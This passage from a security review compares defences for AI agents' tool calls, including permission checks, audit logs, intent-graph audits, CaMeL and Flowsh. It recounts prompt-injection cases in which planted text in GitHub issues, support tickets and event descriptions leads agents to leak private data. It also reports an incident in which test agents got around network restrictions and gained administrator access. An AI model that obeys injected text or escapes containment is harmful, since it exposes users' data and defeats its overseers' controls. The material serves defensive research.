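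Christodorescu and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that organisations use approvals, permission scoping and auditing to support incident response and to reduce the blast radius of failures, which is how much harm one compromised component or stolen credential can do. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* provides experimental evidence that logs do not block attacks. The study removed controls one at a time from a program that runs agents' tool calls. Of 18 attacks, 6 succeeded when it removed the check that a caller had permission for an operation, and none succeeded when it removed the audit log.

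Logs can still make later attacks less likely to succeed, because attackers often try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the hypothetical success rate of 0.6% per attempt, an attacker with 25 attempts has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. If an alert on refused calls led the insurer to suspend the agent after three attempts, the chance would fall to 1.8%.

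*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulated disguised injections against a defence that marked untrusted text and used a language model to detect attacks. The defence reduced the success rate of single attempts from 62.8% to 6.6%, but every attacker allowed up to 25 attempts succeeded. The simulation favoured the attacker by assuming that the defence weakened with each attempt. Even without this assumption, if each attempt had an independent 6.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 25 would succeed is more than 80%. Repeating a forbidden call does not help an attacker against a fixed rule, which refuses it every time.

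### The intent-graph study

The clearest evidence on adding permission checks in stages comes from *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, November 2026). Shavit had a language model turn each user request into an intent graph, a plan that lists the tools a task needs, limits on their arguments and the order of the steps. The model receives only the request, the agent's standing instructions and the list of available tools, so text injected into a document cannot change the plan. Ordinary code then compares every call with the plan, typically in about six microseconds.

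For the clerk's request, the graph might allow `find_customer` and then `update_address`, both only for customer 4182. In one test task, a user asked who was invited to a networking event. The event's description contained an instruction to email an attacker, and the undefended agent followed it. The plan contained only calendar and contact lookups, so the audit would have blocked the email.

Shavit used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks. The main results cover 76 tasks held out from development. The audit starts with an allowlist of the tools in the plan, then adds checks on arguments. Shavit calls these checks scopes, although they are finer than OAuth scopes. The full set adds the order of the steps and two minor checks.

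| Checks in use | Successful attacks | Benign tasks flagged | Benign tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | None | None |
| Tool allowlist | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Allowlist and scope checks | 5.5% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Full set | 3.3% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

A task counts as flagged if the audit blocked at least one of its calls or marked one for review.

The allowlist provided most of the protection. The scope checks prevented about half of the remaining attacks but doubled the share of legitimate tasks that were flagged. The full set reduced attack success by another 2.2 percentage points and nearly doubled the share of legitimate tasks that were blocked.

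The results are consistent with compounding. The allowlist alone let through 10.2% of attacks. In a separate test, the allowlist and ordering rules, without scope checks, let through 8.1%. Of the attacks that passed the allowlist, the scope checks thus let through 54% and the ordering rules 79%. If these effects were independent, all three controls together would let through 10.2% × 0.54 × 0.79, or 4.4%. The measured rate was 3.3%, with a confidence interval from 1.7% to 5.0%, so it does not differ clearly from that prediction. However, all the checks rely on the same plan. If the model wrongly included a tool for sending email in the plan and left its arguments unrestricted, the allowlist and the scope check would both fail.

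False alarms rise with each added check because a legitimate call also has to pass every one. If three independent checks each wrongly refuse 5% of legitimate calls, together they refuse 14.3% of them (1 − 0.95³). In Shavit's tests, at least 15% of the legitimate tasks needed a tool that the plan omitted, so even a perfect check against the plan would have interfered with them.

Shavit recovered some of the lost work by exempting tools that only read the user's own data, because an injected lookup does little harm unless the agent then writes or sends something. With this exemption, the allowlist and scope checks blocked 8.8% of legitimate tasks. The audit stopped as many harmful steps as before, and 4.3% of attacks reached a harmful step. A reasoning model then reviewed the calls that the audit still flagged. In a test using one plan for each task, it reduced the share of legitimate tasks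 flagged from 27.6% to 21.1% and approved none of the 226 flagged harmful calls.

All of these security figures come from replayed traces. Shavit checked what the audit would have flagged in them, but no agent ran with the audit in place. The method assumes that an agent gives up when the audit blocks a call, but a real agent might find another route to the attacker's goal. It also counts a blocked legitimate task as a failure, although a real agent might find a permitted way to finish it. The replay therefore probably makes the audit look both safer and more disruptive than it would be in use.

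The recordings also come from one agent, running a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. In a small live trial with GPT-5.2, the agent followed none of 20 injected instructions even without a defence, so the audit had no successful attacks to reduce. Nobody tried attacks designed to get around the audit. The percentages therefore compare the checks on an older, easily misled agent and don't measure how much they would protect a current one.

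A simpler defence that filters out unneeded tools before the agent starts also did well. In live runs with the same agent, 6.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed as many legitimate tasks as without a defence. This is further evidence that limiting the tools provides most of the benefit, although live runs and replays are not directly comparable.

The audit gave no protection when an intruder took over a user's session, because the intruder's requests produced new plans and the agent's calls matched them. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the audit detected 76.2% of injected calls but only 5.3% of an intruder's actions, which is no better than chance. The insurer would need to rely on authentication to stop such an intruder.

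### Other studies that add or remove controls

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* removed 16 checks one at a time and repeated all its tests after each removal. The additional attacks that succeeded add up to 18, the total number in the test. This suggests that only one check could stop each attack, so the checks did not back each other up in this test. Some removals let through no additional attacks in the main test but caused failures in tests aimed at the missing check, so those checks were still useful.

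The study assumed that a trusted host had already identified the caller, so it tested the use of an identity but not authentication. In a weaker configuration, removing the identity check raised successful attacks from 11 to 14.

Two other studies found a similar pattern. In *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a monitoring system for agents on scientific supercomputers detected all four test attacks. Disabling any one of its four specialised checks let through only the attack that check was designed to catch. In *ACLE-MCP* (2026), which tested checks on calls to remote tools, removing the receipt check let through calls with missing or forged receipts, while all legitimate tasks still succeeded. Researchers who design both the attacks and the checks are likely to get such neat results. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026), which tested policy enforcement, identity and isolation layer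 by layer, warns that its policy may reflect the structure of its own test attacks.

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, added defences and included authentication. An automated scanner attacked four small test servers, with these results:

| Defences on the test server | Problems found |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Filter for suspicious phrases | 25 |
| Limits on use | 6 |
| Both, with authentication for the tool list and removal of secrets from text | 0 |

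The last six problems were tool lists open to anyone, so they disappeared only when the server required authentication. This shows that the other defences do not replace authentication, but the result follows almost directly from what the scanner looked for. The usage limits helped partly because they cut off the scanner before it reached the harmful step.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) comes closest to testing all four controls. It combined signed messages between agents, cleaning of untrusted text, limited privileges and detection of unusual behaviour, which together cut the injection success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. However, signing messages between agents differs from authenticating callers at a tool server, and detecting unusual behaviour is only one use of an audit log.

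| Study | Authentication | Permissions | Validation | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Not tested | Tested | Limits on arguments only | Not tested |
| *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* | Assumed | Tested | Partly tested | Tested |
| Maiorano | Tested for the tool list | Not tested | Phrase filter only | Not tested |
| *Beyond Single-Model Injection* | Tested between agents | Tested | Tested on text | Anomaly detection only |

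None of these studies measures the effect of authentication, scoped permissions, input validation and an audit log by adding or removing each one on the same tool server. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it a key unanswered question whether an agent system's layers fail independently enough for defence in depth to provide real assurance.

### When one control weakens another

An audit log can undermine authentication if it stores secrets. Kim and colleagues list logging among the ways agents can leak personal data, and logs can leak credentials too. If the records server logged every request in full, it would also log the header containing clerk 27's token. Anyone who could read the log could then use that token until it expired. The server should record the user and scopes from the token but not the token itself. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* follows this rule by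 keeping authentication tokens and protected content out of its records of refused requests.

Logs also use storage. In the same study, 1,000 tasks produced about 10,000 audit entries, and the program kept all of them in memory. If the insurer's log fills up, the records server must either refuse calls or run them without a record. An attacker could try to fill the log by sending many requests.

Narrow permissions can weaken human approval by producing too many requests for it. Suppose a rule sends 80% of harmful calls to a clerk for approval and lets the rest run. If the clerk wrongly approves 10% of the harmful calls, the share that gets through is

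0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

A stricter rule sends 90% of harmful calls to the clerk, along with many more harmless ones. If the clerk starts approving requests out of habit and lets through half of the harmful ones, the share becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

With these invented rates, the stricter rule nearly doubles the number of harmful calls that get through. Yang's results show how much can depend on the reviewer. One judge often sent actions to a person for review. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if the person stopped all the actions it sent, and 9.8% if the person stopped none.

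Refusing every request is not a solution either, because it blocks legitimate work. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, declining all high-risk approvals in the weaker configuration reduced successful attacks from 11 to 3, but it also reduced completed legitimate tasks from 24 to 14 out of 25. The insurer could reduce requests by letting clerks' agents look up records without approval and requiring it only for changes.

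One check can also interfere with the data another relies on. *DefenseComposer* (2026) combined 13 defences for agents and describes how an earlier one can remove context that a later one needs, or damage a tool's arguments. At the insurer, a privacy filter might replace "12 Mill Lane, Leeds" with "[ADDRESS]" before the agent reads the letter. The agent could then put "[ADDRESS]" into its call to `update_address`. A strict validator would reject the call, but a loose one would let the placeholder be saved as the customer's address. This could happen even if the filter and the validator had each passed their own tests.

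Sharing information between controls does not always help. When Shavit fed the results of the intent-graph audit into a separate detector for stolen sessions, the detector caught 19.5% of an intruder's actions, down from 24.2%, because those results contained no information about who was using the session. The test used artificial sessions, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

An extra layer can also reduce useful work without improving the worst case. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* added model-based defences to policy enforcement in ordinary code. The added defences reduced the success rate of single injection attempts to 0.3% but made no difference against a fully compromised model, which still succeeded in 23.1% of cases. They also prevented 4.5% of legitimate tasks.

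Testing controls separately can underestimate how often they will wrongly refuse requests when combined. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards for chat models. From each safeguard's separate results, they estimated that the combination would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. Chat safeguards differ from checks on tool calls, but the insurer also has to predict how its controls will behave together. It should therefore test ordinary address changes with all its controls running in their real order.

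## What can still go wrong when every control works?

A tool call can still do harm when all four controls work, because none of them checks whose text led the model to make it. For example, injected text in a policyholder's letter could lead the support agent to send customer 4182's post to a thief.

### Why models mix data and instructions

Older computer systems addressed a similar problem by keeping data and instructions apart. A processor can mark an area of memory as writable or executable but not both, which makes it harder for an outsider's data to run as a program. A parameterised query similarly separates a database command from its values.

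A language model has no such separation. The host joins its own instructions, the clerk's request, the tool definitions and the letter into one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The host can put markers around the letter, but they are also text, and the model has to learn to treat them as boundaries. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past such markers, and conjectures that they always will.

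Models follow injected text at widely different rates in different tests. In Goel's test, an agent on GPT-5.1 followed instructions planted in a code repository in nine of ten runs, while in Shavit's live trial GPT-5.2 followed none of the 20 injected instructions. The tests were small and used different attacks, so they do not show that the newer model is safe.

Forbidding a model to follow any instruction it finds in data would also prevent useful work, such as learning to use a service by reading its documentation. An attacker doesn't always need an instruction, either. A letter with a false address can cause a harmful tool call even if the model treats every word of it as data.

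### Two demonstrations

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The researchers created a fictional user with several private repositories and a public one, where anyone can report a problem. They planted an instruction in a problem report, then, acting as the user, asked an agent running Claude Opus 4 to look through the reports. The agent read the private repositories and published details from them in the public one, including the user's salary.

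The agent used GitHub's official tool server with the owner's account, which had access to all the repositories. By default, the host application asked the owner to confirm each call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow every call and stop watching. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone.

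The owner's request needed only the public repository, so a token limited to that repository would have prevented this leak by denying the agent access to the private ones. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, also suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. That rule would block legitimate work that needs two, such as comparing a public problem report with private code.

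*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises a similar demonstration by General Analysis, using Supabase, a database service for software developers. A developer asks a coding agent to list recent support tickets, one of which contains an injected instruction. The agent then copies private data where the ticket's author can read it. It can do this because its database role bypasses row-level security, the rules about who may see which rows.

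Willison calls the underlying combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that may be malicious, and a way to send data out. The insurer's support agent already has the first two, and would have the third if it could write letters or emails.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that row-level security remains fully enforced. The second point is not very reassuring, because the company also acknowledges that the tool server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings that told the model not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with language filters. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. The company now advises developers never to connect agents directly to live data. The insurer cannot follow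 this advice because its support agent's job is to change live records.

Both cases show that the attack can work, but they don't show how often it happens. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) links a real unauthorised software release to a prompt injection flaw in an agent that read GitHub issues. However, that agent's permissions were already far too broad, because it could run shell commands at any GitHub user's request.

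### Which risks can a tool server's developer fix?

*Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) classifies the ten risks in the OWASP MCP Top 10, a list from a non-profit that publishes security guidance, by where each risk's cause is best addressed: the tool server, a gateway or the protocol. Neither a server's developer nor a gateway's operator can fully remove a risk in the protocol tier.

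They also rate how much trust a correctly built control deserves, using four questions:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can a unit test prove that the control works? | Go to question 2 | Go to question 3 |
| 2. Can someone bypass it without exploiting a bug? | Go to question 3 | High confidence |
| 3. Does it work predictably for threats that pass through the server, but fail for threats from elsewhere? | Medium confidence | Go to question 4 |
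| 4. Can someone get around it with disguised text, new wording or the model's unpredictability? | Low confidence | Apply the questions again |

A check that rejects expired tokens gets a high rating, because a unit test can prove it works and an attacker would have to find a bug to bypass it. Attackers can evade a filter for injected instructions by rewording the instructions, so the filter gets a low rating.

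The full classification is:

| Risk | Tier | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets | Server | High |
| Permissions that grow too broad | Server | High |
| Weak authentication and authorization | Server | High |
| Compromised software components | Server | Medium |
| Command injection | Server | Medium |
| Missing audit records | Gateway | Medium |
| Unapproved tool servers | Gateway | Medium |
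| Poisoned tool descriptions | Protocol | Low |
| Injected text that changes what the agent is trying to do | Protocol | Low |
| Injected or excessive information in the model's context | Protocol | Low |

The ratings describe what a good implementation can achieve, not what most servers do. Authentication has a high rating, although Zhou and colleagues found a flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested. Command injection has only a medium rating because a misled model can still request a harmful operation with valid arguments.

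Krakauer and Schaad state that anyone who applies the four questions will get the same tier and confidence rating, but they do not report testing this with other people. The questions also don't determine the tier. Command injection and missing audit records get the same answers, yet command injection belongs to the server and missing audit records belong to the gateway. The two differ in whether the threat enters the server or extends across several servers, and none of the questions covers this distinction.

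### The file-transfer server

Krakauer and Schaad applied their framework to a tool server for managed file transfer, software that companies use to exchange files under central control. The highly rated controls worked as expected. For example, the server reliably rejected expired tokens.

The most informative result was a failed attempt to label trusted content. The developers wrapped text in unique identifiers that recorded its source, hoping to restore the separation between data and instructions. At the insurer, the records server might tag a customer's notes this way to distinguish them from the insurer's own text. The tags failed because MCP has no way to carry or recognise such a boundary.

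The other findings are weaker evidence of a technical limit. The developers left out a feature for hiding sensitive fields because users needed those fields, which does not show that hiding them was impossible. They also left gateway controls to their customers, so the study did not test them.

The researchers studied a single case, a project they took part in. They acknowledge the risk of bias and reduced it by fixing their questions in advance and reporting failures. They did not measure attack rates, so it is unclear how often a model ignored the tags. Supabase's experience with warnings around query results independently supports the finding that text added by a server cannot reliably control how a model reads other text.

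Krakauer and Schaad describe an "architectural ceiling" that better server code cannot raise, and argue that removing the cause requires changing the protocol, MCP. That might not be enough, because the model would still read everything as one sequence. A new field marking untrusted text would help mainly if a program outside the model used it to block calls. The framework deliberately leaves out defences in the host, where such a program could run, so the ceiling applies only to what server developers can achieve.

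### Seven requirements for authorization

In their September 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for authorizing agents, and rate how well MCP with OAuth 2.1 meets them within one organisation:

| Requirement | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each call through a verified chain of principals | Partial | The token does not carry the person responsible |
| State explicitly what authority someone has delegated | Substantial | Scopes do not describe the task |
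| Narrow authority at each hop | None | MCP has no mechanism for this |
| Limit what permitted calls reveal together | None | Nothing tracks combined use |
| End authority when it is no longer needed | Substantial | Tokens expire by the clock, not when the task ends |
| Check each call outside the model | Substantial | The checks ignore arguments and earlier calls |
| Keep tamper-resistant logs that lead back to people | Partial | Each server keeps its own log |

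The ratings are based on published specifications, not tests of running systems, and some are debatable. Many access tokens name the user, as clerk 27's does, so the first gap mainly affects longer chains of agents. The review also rates checks on each call as substantial but says elsewhere that MCP's authorization rules do not address them. That rating seems to reflect the token and scope checks that a tool server performs.

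### Narrowing authority at each hop

If *A₀* is the authority that the clerk gives the first agent, and *A₁* and *A₂* are what later agents receive, the third requirement is

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂

No agent may pass on more authority than it received. Suppose a clerk asks the support agent only to summarise the morning's letters. One letter contains injected text requesting a change of address, and the support agent passes that request to the correspondence agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. If the correspondence agent has its own token with `customers:update`, the records server will accept the call. A task that only allowed reading letters has then changed a customer's record, even though every program authenticated correctly.

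Macaroons, a kind of capability system, can prevent this growth. Surapani and colleagues rate capability systems as complete on this requirement within their own scope, and rate no other family of systems as highly. But without a common vocabulary, the records server could not determine whether a scope called `post:handle`, presented by another company's agent, is narrower than `customers:read`.

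Amazon Bedrock Agents also gets the lowest rating here because an agent calls another using the permissions of its service role, rather than a narrower set of the permissions the user delegated.

### What permitted calls reveal together

The requirement to limit combined information is harder to meet, because each call may be harmless by itself. Suppose the insurer lets an agent see total claims for groups of customers but not the claims of any individual:

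| Permitted request | Answer |
|---|---|
| Total claims by Leeds customers | £840,000 |
| Total claims by Leeds customers outside Mill Lane | £836,500 |

If customer 4182 is the only customer in Mill Lane, the agent can work out by subtraction that this person claimed £3,500. It has then followed every rule but still obtained a figure the rules were meant to protect.

Database researchers call this the inference problem. Standard remedies include auditing the sequence of queries and adding random noise to the answers. Surapani and colleagues explain that these methods do not transfer well to agents, which combine different kinds of results through ordinary language. A personal assistant with access to calendars, locations, emails and contacts might infer a relationship that isn't recorded in any of them. Noise would also make many tools useless, since a clerk who looks up an address needs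 the exact one.

None of the ten families of mechanism compared in the review more than partially meets this requirement, though a solution may have been published outside its 89 sources. Simple limits can still help. Invariant Labs' one-repository rule prevents an agent from combining information from two repositories, and the insurer could similarly restrict each task to one customer. These rules limit how much an agent can combine, but they include no check on what it could infer or whether the task requires that knowledge.

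### Blocking untrusted data outside the model

Information-flow control can stop many injected actions even if the model follows the injected text. A program outside the model labels data, tracks the labels as the agent uses the data, and checks them before an action takes effect.

An integrity label records whether data is trusted. Anything derived from a mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If *R(x)* and *R(y)* are the permitted readers of two documents, the readers of anything derived from both are

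R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

If clerks and supervisors may read one file, and supervisors and auditors may read another, only supervisors may receive a summary of both. This restriction gives some protection against combining permitted data, but not when the user may read every source separately.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) explains two rules that use these labels. The integrity rule permits an action only if the decision to take it and all relevant arguments come from trusted sources. The confidentiality rule permits data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. In the GitHub demonstration, the confidentiality rule would have blocked the post because the public was not allowed to read the private repositories.

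*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds a failure to control information flow in all of them. This explains the researchers' interest in controlling that flow, but they chose the cases, so the finding may not hold for every attack.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the letter

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") uses two language models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a privileged model that writes a plan from the user's trusted request and a quarantined model that processes untrusted data without access to tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the security rules before every tool call.

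For the clerk's request, the plan might be:

```python
letter = read_letter(customer_id=4182)
address = quarantined_model("Find the new address", letter)
update_address(customer_id=4182, address=address)
```

The privileged model writes these lines before either model reads the letter. Injected text therefore cannot add a call to `export_customers` or replace customer 4182 with another customer. It can still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address. The interpreter will label that address as untrusted, but the insurer has to decide whether to allow it.

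The strict integrity rule would block the change because the address came from an untrusted letter, but it would also block honest customers' changes. The insurer could make an exception, called an endorsement, that treats an address as trusted once a clerk has compared it with the letter. The comparison would catch an address that the model had misread or invented, but not a letter forged by a thief. Authenticating the sender would show where a message came from, but not whether its contents are correct or safe.

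### Results and costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks on AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) says the loss of useful work is comparatively modest and should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

CaMeL also takes effort to adopt. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that its plans are written in a restricted form of Python that still has features that make programs hard to check, and recommends a language designed for security instead. Developers of a tool server cannot add CaMeL on their own because it changes how the host runs the model, so Supabase recommends it to companies that run the whole system, including the language model.

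Fides tracks labels in a similar way and can hide untrusted content from the model that plans the task. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that Fides completed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks securely, with a modest loss compared with unprotected agents.

Flowsh, published in November 2026 by researchers mostly at Microsoft, extends the method to the shell, where a command's effects are hard to predict. It runs each command in a sandbox and records which files and websites the command reads. It holds file changes until it has checked them, and blocks forbidden network requests before they are sent. A person can then approve or reject any actions that Flowsh cannot show to be safe.

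The researchers compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety:

| Tasks | Approvals per completed task | Change in task completion |
|---|---|---|
| 17 knowledge-work tasks | 5.8 times fewer | Down 7.9 percentage points |
| Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks | 22.5 times fewer | Down 9.7 percentage points |

In a separate test without approvals, none of 19 prompt injection attacks succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection. This is stronger evidence than a test in which attacks might have failed only because the model ignored them. But 19 attacks is a small sample, and the protection depends on correct labels and on a monitor that covers every route.

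Fewer requests should also reduce approval fatigue. The Flowsh study cites Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of permission requests, although most of those requests may have been harmless.

Labels also become less useful over a long task. Nobody can yet track reliably which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the system must give the output the combined restrictions of everything the model read. After the support agent has read one untrusted letter, all its later output may count as untrusted, even output unrelated to the letter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. CaMeL and Fides reduce it by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model.

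If the insurer endorses too little, clerks must approve routine work, but endorsing too much can let untrusted text reach sensitive tools. The labels can also be wrong. If the insurer marked its whole customer database as trusted, the notes field would count as trusted even where it contained a customer's own words.

### What information-flow control takes for granted

Information-flow control does not protect a route that its monitor misses. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents in internal training and tests, with some safeguards switched off, got around network restrictions through a shared service for software packages. The agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. The incident shows that an agent may find a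 gap in its containment while pursuing an ordinary task, though it does not show that containment can never work.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) and the earlier systems it builds on assume that the user, the planning model and the tools' code are trustworthy. Flowsh also treats tool descriptions as trusted. A tool description written to mislead the model breaks that assumption. The planning model reads the description alongside the clerk's request, so the description can influence the plan before any untrusted letter arrives.

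Surapani and colleagues recommend tying a tool's approval to its version and a hash of its schema, and reviewing the tool again after any change. This would have detected the change in the WhatsApp demonstration if the hash also covered the tool's description. But a hash cannot reveal that a description was already malicious when the insurer approved it. To detect this, someone has to compare the description with what the tool's code does. AgenTRIM automates part of this work by reconstructing a tool's interface from its code and recorded behaviour.
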